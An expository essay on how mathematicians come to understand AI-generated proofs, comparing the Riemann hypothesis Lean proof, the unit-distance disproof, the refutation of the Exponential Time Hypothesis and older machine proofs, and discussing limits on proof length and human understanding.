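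The draft is also unusually clear about what is missing. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from two supporting estimates, which it proves from published theorems, and one main inequality, labeled (M), which is an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers. The draft doesn't prove (M) but reduces it to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical language. It proves none of these outright, and it identifies which facts it takes from the Lean code. Someone who studies all 265 pages will know what remains to be explained, but will still have to trust Lean for much of the difficult part.

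Two shorter accounts followed. McBurnett reports that Rubinstein published a 45-page outline of Sernau's shortened proof, and that Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a readable 73-page account. Claude drafted Adriazola's text under his direction, and the text identifies the steps still taken on trust.

Lean checks the code but not these accounts, so an AI-written exposition could misdescribe a step undetected. To catch the error, someone has to compare the exposition with the code or understand the mathematics well enough to notice it. Naskręcki's links to exact places in the Lean files make the comparison easier.

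Software alone has made little progress in making sense of the code. The online map mentioned earlier uses a program to classify each file by field of mathematics, but its results match a language model's classifications only about half the time. The map can help readers navigate the files, but understanding a file requires at least knowing its subject.

Experts have also started to explain the proof to one another in person. On 1 December Jack Thorne, a Cambridge number theorist who works on automorphic forms and Galois representations, gave a talk about it there. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of mathematicians packed the main lecture theatre. Thorne had no part in the discovery, but the proof draws heavily on his field. Experts like him matter a great deal because they can answer a colleague's questions directly instead of referring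 the colleague to a file.

The company Axiom has extended the method to the zeta functions of other number systems. These systems, called number fields, are made by adding, for instance, √2 to the fractions. Each has its own zeta function, and the extended Riemann hypothesis makes the corresponding claim about its zeros. For √2, the claim already follows from Alpöge's result, because the new zeta function is the product of the ordinary one and a Dirichlet L-function. The zeta functions of many other number fields can't be broken down into Dirichlet L-functions. McBurnett reports that within ten days Axiom had extended the method to whole families of number fields, assuming three published theorems.

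### A proof that people could read

On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil at Stanford posted a 940-page attempt to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Vakil had intended to wait another year before posting it, and the number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo regards the manuscript as far from ready.

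About ninety people, working with AI coding agents, then formalized the manuscript in Lean. According to McBurnett, they found 293 statements that were false as printed, though some of these may be slips that a small correction would repair. More importantly, they showed that the whole claim depends on one step that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Proving that step would prove the hypothesis, so the rest of the manuscript brings a proof no closer.

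Unlike Alpöge's release, Masullo's draft had a human author who had written every step in prose for other mathematicians. This made it possible to study, and although the proof was wrong, people now understand quite well why. They can name the decisive step and explain in one sentence why it makes the argument circular, so nobody needs to read 940 pages or trust a computer to see the error. The same combination of people, AI and Lean could do similar work on a correct proof by finding its decisive steps and stating them in terms a person can remember.

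### How much do people understand so far?

The plan passes the test of explanation because a number theorist can tell a colleague, without notes, why a ceiling on the weighted count forces the zeros onto the line. The number theorist can also vary this part of the proof. For example, if the best available ceiling grew like x^0.7, the argument would still rule out zeros with real part above 0.7, but not those with real part between 0.5 and 0.7.

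To rebuild the ceiling itself, someone would have to show why the chain of theta lifts works. Rubinstein cannot yet do this in full, and his thirteen hypotheses mark the gaps in his account. Adriazola also takes some steps on trust. Some people may understand more than these texts explain, and Thorne is well placed to be one of them. But a claim to understand the whole proof would be more convincing with a written argument that others could follow without the code.

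There is better evidence that people can predict how the method varies. In his note, Alpöge said he expected it to work for the extended Riemann hypothesis, and Axiom's work soon partly confirmed this. He evidently understood some of what the argument depended on, though he hadn't mastered all of it. Axiom's result also shows that the method has a use beyond the original theorem. Whether this counts as human understanding depends on whether a person or an AI system saw how to adapt the method. The new problem is also closely related to the original, so the evidence would be stronger if someone used the chain of lifts on a question unrelated to zeros of zeta functions.

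Mathematicians as a community seem to understand the proof better than any one person does. Torres quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so specialists already exist for many of its parts. A newcomer can also start learning it from people other than Alpöge. But few people, if any, have had time to become experts in how the parts connect, which is where the proof's new ideas seem to lie.

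No one has yet published a second proof either. Second proofs often show which features of the first were essential. Sernau's rewrite is not a second proof, because it follows the original development in shorter form.

On the day of the release, Tao compared three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. He uses "proof digestion" for the work that follows a discovery, such as checking, explaining and simplifying it. He put the Riemann proof at the undigested end because it existed only in Lean, but it has since moved away from that end. Rubinstein's list of thirteen hypotheses offers a fairly concrete way to measure further progress. Each time someone proves one of them in ordinary mathematical prose, and other number theorists can explain that proof, people rely on the machine for one less step.

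## How well have other machine-found results been understood?

Mathematicians understood the unit-distance disproof of May 2026 much faster than they are coming to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nine of them published an explanation at about the time OpenAI announced the result, with a simpler and more general version of the AI's argument.

### The unit-distance disproof

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with a spacing of one unit gives nearly 2n pairs, and a finer grid can give more. Suppose the unit is √65 times the spacing. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a unit step can go 1 across and 8 up, 8 across and 1 up, 4 across and 7 up, or 7 across and 4 up. Each of these steps can also go left instead of right, and down instead of up. Every point far from the edge then has 16 others at distance one,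 so a large grid has about 8n pairs.

The number 65 works well because it is 5 × 13. A step of a across and b up can be written as the complex number a + bi. Then 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i), and the two factors in each pair are mirror images. Multiplying one factor from each pair gives steps in the grid, such as (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Including another prime of the right kind, such as 17, doubles the choices and gives 32 steps. But the steps also get longer, so the grid needs more points to hold them. The number of pairs per point therefore grows more slowly than any power of n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better.

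Erdős used more primes within one number system, while OpenAI's model kept the set of primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems. Mathematicians form these systems by adding numbers such as i, √5 and √13 to the fractions. In some of them, a single prime such as 101 splits into many mirror-image pairs of factors, and each pair gives another choice of factor. Every number in these systems is still a complex number, so it marks a point in the plane.

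Larger systems need more points, but the number of unit pairs rises faster. In an invented example, a system of size f might give 10^f points and 11^f unit pairs. Since 11 is about 10^1.04, n points would then have about n^1.04 unit pairs, however large f became. Any such fixed exponent above 1 would contradict Erdős's conjecture.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) proves all this in a few pages for readers who have taken a graduate course in algebraic number theory. It also simplifies the argument. The model's proof balanced the benefit of using several primes against the drawback of having to make them all split. Will Sawin saw that one prime is enough if you allow high powers of its factors, and the group found the model's version "unnecessarily subtle". The number systems come from a construction of the 1960s. The simplified proof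 gives an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but people soon began to improve on it. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites a discussion of the best exponent that began on the forum MathOverflow on 21 May, the day after the announcement.

Sawin could also name a sister problem where the idea is likely to fail, which asks how few different distances n points can have. There, a helpful prime of size p improves the count by a factor of only about 1 + 1/p, too little to make up for what is lost by using a larger number system. He could explain why people had missed the construction, too. In any fixed number system, the method only reproduces Erdős's old bound, so someone trying one system after another would see no reason to go on. Jacob Tsimerman had tried a varying family of systems, but of limited size, and made no progress.

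So the group could explain the proof, rebuild it, vary it and predict its limits. They were more reserved about how much it had taught them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, gave a moderated yes to the question of whether people now understood discrete geometry better. The disproof showed that number theory is more useful in the subject than anyone had suspected, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tools. Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the same experts could have found the counterexample with a similar amount of work, though they had little reason to look for one without the AI's claim. If she is right, they already knew nearly everything they needed to understand the proof.

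The formal proof is much longer than the few pages of prose. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a version with 14,831 lines of Lean and an independent one with roughly 33,000, even though both assume two older theorems without proving them. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Lance Fortnow shows where such extra length can come from, using a classic proof that comes down to a single formula. One step, the claim that a computer can evaluate the formula quickly, is so obvious that he had left it out of an earlier account, but it is very complicated in Lean.

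### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Outside researchers produced simpler proofs that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false within two days. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "x or y or not z". With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ choices, or about 10³⁰. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes an algorithm from 1985 that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps for n variables, which is still about 10²¹ when n is 100. The hypothesis implies that better algorithms cannot bring the base arbitrarily close to 1. Because it is false, they can achieve any base above 1. For example, some algorithm takes fewer than 1.01ⁿ steps when n is large enough, provided the list of conditions is not enormous.

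OpenAI released its refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) as a paper and a Lean proof. The paper is 67 pages long, according to *ETH Is Dead* (Hermes, 2026). Anthropic's own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026), reports that a Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and that Anthropic researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The website that hosts it labels each paper by how much of it people understand, and this one is labelled "Human understanding: some parts".

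Shiva Kintali posted a simplified version of OpenAI's proof on 26 October, the day of the announcement, and Ryan O'Donnell had posted another by 28 October. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's version to anyone who wants to understand the argument. He thought both men were smart to aim for simplicity instead of the fastest possible algorithm. Kintali names four ingredients: sparsification, bounded occurrences, spectral replacement and rational interpolation. Complexity theorists already knew sparsification well. It breaks a 3-SAT problem into a manageable number of others with few conditions on each variable, and the researchers who proposed the hypothesis had developed it.

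Fortnow could also explain what the refutation does not affect. The travelling salesman problem, for example, can be rewritten as a 3-SAT problem, but the rewriting adds so many variables that the faster algorithm gives no advantage. He reported that Bernardo Subercaseaux had used the result to speed up the simulation of a class of theoretical machines. All this came within two days of the release.

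A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass produced a different proof, only 18 pages long, which they call elementary and self-contained. In a statement quoted by Cook (2026) in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, they credit ChatGPT with extensive help in learning about the problem, exploring constructions and turning sketches into proofs. They say the main ideas were their own. A week earlier, Siggy (2026), a blogger with a doctorate in physics, had outlined the argument for a wider public in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*.

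### VP ≠ VNP

The proof of VP ≠ VNP, from 23 November, is too recent for a fair comparison, but the theorem is easy to illustrate. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) uses the table with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9. To compute either the determinant or the permanent, you multiply three numbers, one from each row and column, in all six possible ways. The determinant adds three of the products and subtracts the other three, which gives 225 − 225 = 0. The permanent adds all six to get 450. The minus signs allow shortcuts that make large determinants easy to compute.

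Anthropic released a paper and a Lean proof that the permanent has no comparable shortcut if you can only add and multiply. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), computing the permanent of an n × n table takes at least about 2^((log n)^(4/3)) operations, up to a constant in the exponent. Ignoring that constant and taking logarithms to base 2, this minimum is roughly n² when n is about 250 and n¹⁰ when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The exponent of n eventually passes any fixed number, but it rises extremely slowly. The best known method needs far more operations than this minimum.

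Within a day, then, a general reader could find out what the theorem meant, but Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) reported on 25 November that only Lean, and no human mathematician, had checked the proof.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released far more papers than specialists could absorb. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. Fortnow's *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) lists a proof of the unique games conjecture and a faster way to multiply matrices among the computer science results. Fortnow had Claude build a webpage to help people find their way around them.

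Some of the manuscripts soon needed correction. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript. The other two relied on the same construction. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) adds that OpenAI had revised more than a dozen others by 8 October. By then it had formalized 300 of its main results, so anyone who wanted to rely on the rest had to check them in other ways.

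Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected specialists' reactions from the first days. Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major open problems in his field in the group theory section. Henry Wilton listed three results he cared about and said there were at least ten more. He found that the write-ups varied wildly in quality and expected to need months to check and digest them. Nicholas Williams agreed that it would take a while and insisted that the goal must always be human understanding.

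Roman Sauer, by contrast, recognized a favourite trick of his overnight in OpenAI's model's solutions to two problems. The problems had seemed to him to have nothing in common. The trick is to replace a geometric space with a related object from the study of dynamical systems, and the model had also used two papers that developed it. Someone without Sauer's background would have had to learn the trick first, and might not have noticed that both solutions used it.

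In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it* (Calegari, 2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari says OpenAI's papers contain "tremendous ideas" but are "atrociously written" and don't properly credit earlier work. AI proofs don't have to be badly written. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians who explained the unit-distance disproof, thought the AI's paper was quite well written. People at OpenAI had improved its exposition using Codex, the company's programming agent.

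Fortnow thought some of the people complaining had forgotten how badly humans write. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), he recalls spending many hours in 1985 on a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present the details, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition instead. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He really understood the theorem only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof of it. He gave up trying to fully understand some other famous proofs, even after hearing their authors explain them.

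His story shows that opaque proofs existed before AI. It is less reassuring about the 722 manuscripts, because Fortnow had only one proof to read and Håstad could answer questions. Fortnow does point out that readers can now ask an AI system when they get stuck, and he thinks Claude writes up proofs better than OpenAI's model does.

### Two older machine proofs

Computers were finding proofs that people struggled to understand long before LLMs. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether one equation, together with the rules that order and grouping don't matter in a sum, implies all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". If + means "or" and n means "not", the equation is

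n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

Ordinary logic obeys this equation. "Not (neither x nor y)" means that x or y is true, and the other half means that x or not-y is true. Both hold exactly when x is true. The hard part was showing that only Boolean algebra obeys it, which Alfred Tarski and many others tried and failed to do.

In 1996 William McCune's program EQP, at Argonne National Laboratory, found a proof of the Robbins conjecture after about eight days of searching. The proof was a list of long, nested equations. But Steve Winker had already shown that it was enough to find two elements c and d with c + d = c, so people knew what the equations were for. Within two years Bernd Dahn had published a simplified proof that mathematicians could follow. Louis Kauffman later presented the proof in a box notation that made the nesting easier to see.

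Stephen Wolfram found a single equation that does the whole job in January 2000, with automated theorem proving:

((a · b) · c) · (a · ((a · c) · a)) = c.

Here a · b can mean "not both a and b". Checking eight combinations of true and false confirms that the equation holds in ordinary logic. The proof that it implies every other law has 307 steps, and proving even that a · b = b · a takes 104. Wolfram reports in *Who Can Understand the Proof?* that neither he nor anyone else has made much headway in understanding the full proof in a quarter of a century, and he offers it to readers as a challenge.

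People can check any single step, because it only uses one equation to replace part of another. But the intermediate results don't seem to mean anything. Wolfram looked for those that the rest of the proof uses most. He recognized a · b = b · a, but the others, although fairly short, didn't match anything he could find in the mathematical literature. Readers of the Robbins proof at least knew its goal, and Winker's work explained why that goal was worth reaching.

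### Are counterexamples easier to absorb?

The cases differ in how people received them as well as in the mathematics.

| Result | Form of release | Length | Time until a simpler or more readable account | Who wrote it | Idea people took from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-distance disproof (May 2026) | Paper | A few pages in the human version | None; it came out with the announcement | Nine mathematicians | Fix the primes and enlarge the number system |
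| Exponential Time Hypothesis (October 2026) | Papers and Lean code | 67 pages, then 18 in a later proof | At most two days | Kintali and O'Donnell, then Mazor and Pass | Combine sparsification with interpolation |
| VP ≠ VNP (November 2026) | Paper and Lean code | – | A day for the theorem; too early to judge for the proof | Fortnow and Gil, on the theorem | Too early to judge |
| 722 manuscripts (October 2026) | Manuscripts, many with Lean code | 722 papers | Months, by Wilton's estimate | Specialists, one problem at a time | Depends on the result |
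| Robbins problem (1996) | Computer-generated equations | A short list of long equations | Two years | Dahn, then Kauffman | A clearer route to Winker's condition |
| Boolean axiom (2000) | Computer-generated equations | 307 steps | More than 25 years so far | Nobody | None |

The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, noticed in August that counterexamples had settled almost all of the most famous problems LLMs had solved. That might help explain why people could absorb the early results quickly, since a counterexample is a single object to examine, whereas a proof has to deal with every case.

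However, it isn't always clear which is which. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, gives the example of Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Formally, Vinogradov found a number N beyond which there are no exceptions, so N is a counterexample to the claim that exceptions never stop. Nobody thinks of the theorem that way, because nearly all the work went into proving the result for large odd numbers rather than finding N. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is also a mixture, since it consists of one algorithm but requires a proof that the algorithm works for every list of conditions.

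A result about a single object can also be hard to understand. Wolfram's axiom uses only six operations, but nobody can explain why it is enough. The Robbins theorem, which is about every algebra that obeys the equation, was easier to understand. Gowers's observation is also out of date, as he expected, because since August AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP, neither of which is a counterexample.

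Gowers has another idea that explains the cases better. In his part of the paper on unit distances, he suggests measuring how hard a proof is to find by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit-distance disproof, he would first tell the expert to "look for a counterexample" and then to generalize Erdős's grid. Sawin added the hint to let the number systems grow while keeping the primes small. The measure seems to work for reading proofs too. If an expert can rebuild a proof from three or four hints, those hints are most of what a reader has to remember.

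According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, Gowers sees experts react to LLM successes in the same way: they are amazed at first, then look more closely and find an approach that a suitable expert could have discovered with a small hint. He will be more impressed when a model produces something as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, whose method was unlike anything he had considered trying. By his measure, an expert would need more hints to find such a proof, so people would probably take longer to absorb it.

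A hint only works if it refers to something the expert already knows. "Use a tower of number fields" helps because number theorists have studied such towers for sixty years. Sauer needed even less help with his own trick. The only known way to give a hint for Wolfram's proof is to state one of its strange equations, which wouldn't help an expert find the next step.

People also have to be willing to look for the hints. Victor Wang, who worked on the unit-distance explanation, thought participants might have been less willing to check the details if the argument had been a bit longer. In late October, complexity theorists had one famous result to concentrate on, and several of them simplified it. Three weeks earlier, Wilton and many of the colleagues he might have asked for help had been facing at least thirteen results at once.

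## Are there results that no human could understand?

A short argument suggests that some theorems will always be beyond human understanding, even though they have proofs:

1. Some short statements have only very long proofs.
2. A person can read only so many lines in a lifetime.
3. To understand why a theorem is true, a person has to read a proof of it.
4. So there are provable truths that no person can understand.

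Logicians have established the first premise, with a qualification, and nobody disputes the second. The third is much weaker, because people rarely understand a long proof by reading all of it.

### Short statements with very long proofs

Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel found a way to write arithmetical sentences that refer to their own proofs. One such sentence, G, amounts to "G has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols".

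Suppose G had a proof that short. Peano arithmetic could then prove, by checking it, that a short proof of G exists, which is the negation of G. If the axioms are consistent, they can't prove both G and its negation, so G has no short proof and is therefore true. Peano arithmetic can prove G with a proof that checks every string of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and confirms that none is a proof of G, but there aren't enough atoms in the visible universe to write it out.

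Yet a few sentences are enough to explain why G is true, because G has a short proof if we add the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

Gödel's speed-up theorem of 1936 concerns a series of systems. The first covers only numbers, the second adds sets of numbers, the third adds sets of those sets, and so on. Moving up one level gives much shorter proofs of some theorems from the level below, and no computable function limits the saving. For example, some theorem has an n-step proof on the higher level but needs more than 2ⁿ steps on the lower one, and the same holds if 2ⁿ is replaced by any other computable function of n. Buss (2021) notes in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* that Gödel never supplied a proof. The first publicly known one, which counts steps as Gödel did, appeared in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994).

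Harvey Friedman constructed an example that doesn't refer to itself. It concerns lists of trees, or branching diagrams, in which the first tree has at most 11 points, the second at most 12, and so on. Once such a list is long enough, one tree must fit inside a later one. Peano arithmetic can prove this, but its shortest proof has a length of at least 2^(2^(2^…)), a tower of 1,000 twos. There is a short proof in a stronger system one level up.

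At every level of the ladder, some statements have shortest proofs that are vastly longer than the statements themselves. Otherwise, a computer could calculate an upper limit on the length of any statement's shortest proof, then decide whether the statement has a proof by trying every string up to that limit. Logicians have known since 1936 that no computer can decide this.

However, these statements tend to be artificial ones that logicians built for the purpose. Pudlak (1998) explains in *The Lengths of Proofs* that logicians could show that long proofs were unavoidable only for artificial statements, or for natural ones in very weak systems. The chessboard theorem is an example of a natural statement, and resolution is an example of a weak system. Pudlak thought it a very distant goal to show that the four-color theorem has no short proof in ordinary set theory.

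### How much can a person read?

Someone who reads a line every ten seconds for eight hours a day gets through 2,880 lines a day. Working 250 days a year, they would read about 29 million lines in a 40-year career.

| Text | Length | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines | 5,900 days |
| Its final argument alone | About 1.1 million lines | 390 days |
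| Readable edition | 300,000 lines | 104 days |
| Compact edition | 76,000 lines | 26 days |
| Computer search on the 20 × 20 chessboard | 65 million clauses | 22,600 days |

Reading the 17 million lines that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified would take about 16 years without a day off. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, written for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the original. The rest builds the tools the argument needs, including much established theory that Lean's library lacked.

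These figures show that people can't keep up with machines by reading every line. At this pace, a person would need more than 12 years to read the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic's AI wrote in 11 days.

But reading times describe particular texts, not the theorems they prove. Within a week, a rewrite cut the reading time of the Riemann proof from 16 years to 104 days. The longest text in the table would take more than a working lifetime to read, yet the statement it proves can be explained to a child using colors.

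A short reading time can mislead too. Akshay Venkatesh, in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, discusses the equation

x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u.

William McCune used a program called OTTER to prove that this one equation defines a group, the basic algebraic structure for describing symmetry. Every group obeys it, because z cancels first, then y, then x, which leaves u. The hard part is proving that only groups obey it. The program's proof is about 30 lines long and takes five minutes to read, but even the step from the first line to the second is baffling. Smaller steps would each be easier to follow, but Venkatesh points out that they would make the proof unmanageably long.

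### Making long proofs shorter

A million takes a million strokes in tally marks but only seven digits in ordinary notation. Definitions shorten proofs in a similar way, as do lemmas, results that a mathematician proves once and then cites. In Wolfram's proof that a · b = b · a, lemmas replace 83,314 applications of his axiom for logic with 104 steps. Gerhard Gentzen showed in 1935 that every proof in pure logic has a version without lemmas. According to Pudlak, that version can be longer than 2ⁿ, 2^(2ⁿ) or any fixed tower of this kind, where n is the length of the original proof.

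In *Compression is all you need* (2026), Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues measured this effect in Mathlib. They replaced every defined term with its definition and every cited result with its proof, repeating this until only Lean's basic terms were left. The longest entry grew to about 10¹⁰⁴ terms. In Mathlib it is about 600 lines long, according to Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman's *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026).

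Entries also stay short as the mathematics becomes more advanced. The median length is roughly 50 to 120 words and symbols, whether entries rest on a few layers of earlier entries or as many as 300. Each extra layer about doubles the expanded length, so people already work with theorems whose expanded proofs no computer could store. The relevant length is therefore a proof's length once someone has found good definitions.

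Good definitions also let people reason about large pieces of a proof at once. Venkatesh gives the example of treating functions as points in space, with a suitable measure of the distance between them. Suppose g is at most 1 away from both f and h. Then f and h are at most 2 apart, and if they are exactly 2 apart, g must lie halfway between them. This is easy to picture with three dots, but proving it directly requires working through inequalities between integrals. In Venkatesh's words, concepts "enable us to fit big arguments into our small minds". The main problem with the third premise is therefore that a person can understand what an integral argument achieves without reading it line by line.

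Definitions can't shorten everything, though. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 zeros and ones, but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ strings shorter than 990 symbols. So in any system of abbreviations, fewer than one in a thousand of the 1,000-symbol strings can be shortened by more than ten symbols.

Aksenov and colleagues argue that most formal mathematics is hard to shorten too. Their example is the claim that a typical long list of true-or-false conditions has no solution. In March 2026, they expected the shortest proofs of such claims to be exponentially long, because they saw essentially no alternative to trying every possibility. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October weakens this example. If one of the new algorithms makes no random choices, the record of its run is a somewhat shorter proof. That proof could still be far too long to read, but it's hard to see what there would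 be to understand about an arbitrary list beyond the fact that every attempt fails.

### Can a community understand what no member can?

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published a declaration criticizing how AI companies pursue mathematics. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees with them that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbolic calculation and later to computer-assisted proofs. They also accepted the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is too long for any one person to absorb fully.

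Nguyen thinks it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces, as it already does for some human work. Experts are selective about what they learn, and they routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. In his view, formally verified theorems made by machines simply add to the theorems they can use.

Sharing the work does reduce reading time. A hundred people could divide the original Riemann proof among themselves and finish reading it in 59 days. But each would know only 170,000 lines, and somebody would still have to work out how the parts fit together. Selective expertise also works best when somebody has understood each theorem that others cite, and with a machine-made proof there may be no such person.

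Nguyen also calls understanding a luxury "in some sense", since nature is full of things we don't understand. He compares AI to GPS, which people can use to find where they are without expertise. But engineers understand GPS, so it resembles a theorem that some people understand and others only use. His point about luxury doesn't answer the argument for limits either, because one can accept that some truths are beyond us and still agree with him that they are useful.

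### Would machines use different concepts?

Venkatesh is less concerned with length than with the concepts people use. Concepts save mental effort, but so do machines, and he expects the two to compete. He once helped build an elaborate theory to determine whether a single number was positive or negative. He likes the theory, but says he and his coauthor wouldn't have made the effort if a machine could have found the answer. Mathematicians might build fewer such theories, and miss some that could have helped them understand other problems.

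The concepts that suit machines may also differ from those that suit people. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved an olympiad problem about when the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stops changing as n grows. Venkatesh approached it through remainders on division by one prime at a time, because most of the rules of school algebra still hold for these remainders. AlphaProof used remainders on division by ab + 1, which is usually not prime, and so dealt with all the prime factors of ab + 1 together. A trained number theorist can easily translate between the two approaches. But Venkatesh thinks machines might change mathematical language so much that today's mathematicians and those of the near future could barely understand one another without great effort.

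A similar case began in 1952, when Kurt Heegner, a high school teacher, solved a famous problem of Gauss's using functions that Heinrich Weber had favored decades earlier. At one point where Weber's function gives a root of x³ − 2x² + 2x − 2, the function that most modern texts use gives a root of a cubic with a 15-digit coefficient. Mathematicians disregarded Heegner's proof until after his death, partly because Weber's work contained imprecisions and Heegner was an outsider. Venkatesh suggests that Weber's style had also gone out of fashion. Mathematicians eventually found the proof essentially valid, so effort could overcome the barrier.

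### Is human mathematics a small region?

Aksenov and colleagues describe the mathematics that people discover and value as a "vanishingly small subset" of everything that follows from the axioms. Barkeshli and colleagues call it a ribbon. In the model both groups use, the whole grows exponentially with length, while the human part grows only as a power of length. As an illustration, n³ and 2ⁿ are nearly equal when n is 10, but when n is 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

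The evidence for this picture is suggestive but limited. People wrote Mathlib in short, reusable pieces, so its entries may stay short partly because its contributors prefer to work that way. Machine-written proofs are a better test, and the Riemann proof shrank by a factor of more than 200. That seems to place it well inside the region where definitions help, even though the first version looked alien.

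If the picture is right, nearly all provable statements are beyond human understanding, but most of them would interest nobody. It would be more troubling if the shortest proof of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, had 10¹⁰⁰ lines. Aksenov and colleagues raise this possibility and leave open whether such a proof would count as human mathematics.

No AI could find that proof either. Barkeshli and colleagues expect that even agents a billion times faster than people will have to look for proofs that definitions can shorten. If each extra step doubles the search time, an agent a billion times faster can find proofs only about 30 steps longer. Machines therefore need lemmas and definitions too, which gives people some hope of following their proofs. But Wolfram found that the lemmas that help a machine may mean nothing to a person.

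### A limit in principle, of time or of will?

A theorem is beyond human understanding in principle if nobody could grasp why it is true, however much time and help they had. Such theorems may well exist, most likely among arbitrary statements with no pattern behind them. Nobody has identified one that mathematicians care about. The AI results of 2026 are poor evidence that one exists, since a theorem whose proof looks impossible to understand may also have a much shorter proof.

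Those results are much better evidence that human time is limited than that human understanding is, since specialists can fall behind even if they can understand each proof on its own. Shorter editions and shared reading help, but someone still has to work out which ideas matter.

People may also fail to understand a result because they are unwilling to spend the time on it. The readable Riemann proof takes 104 days to read at ten seconds a line, and understanding it would take longer. Many people have worked on that proof because it settles the most famous problem in number theory. A specialist might reasonably decide not to spend months on an equally long proof of an obscure theorem that Lean has already verified.

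## Is studying machine-made mathematics like studying living organisms?

In September 2026, in an online discussion of a science fiction story, a commenter predicted that mathematicians would come to work like biologists, exploring what AI systems had found, trying to understand it and explaining it to other mathematicians. Biologists didn't design the organisms they study, and an organism lives whether or not anyone can explain how. A theorem that a machine has proved is likewise true before anyone understands it. Explanation is still useful in both cases because it is for other people. The commenter added that mathematicians could do this work well only if they preserved their culture, and cited Gowers's *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* on what that would take.

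### The human scientists in Ted Chiang's story

Ted Chiang's story "Catching crumbs from the table" (2000), published in *Nature*, takes the form of an editorial in a scientific journal, written 25 years after the journal last received original research. Metahumans, whose parents chose a gene therapy for them before birth, now dominate science. They pass their findings directly from brain to brain, and the translations into human language puzzle even the most brilliant humans.

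The humans who stay in science have turned to hermeneutics, which usually means interpreting texts but here means interpreting what metahumans do. Some researchers decipher the translated papers. Others take metahuman devices apart, hoping to learn the physics behind them. The most speculative group observes metahuman laboratories from a distance. One is a particle collider under the Gobi Desert, which they study using a neutrino detector they don't understand either.

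Critics in the story compare this to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when they could get European steel tools. The editorial replies that humans and metahumans aren't in competition, that interpretation adds to human knowledge just as original research does, and that humans may notice uses that metahumans would overlook. The last two replies apply better to mathematics than the first, which mathematicians would find hard to give because they and AI companies compete to solve the same problems.

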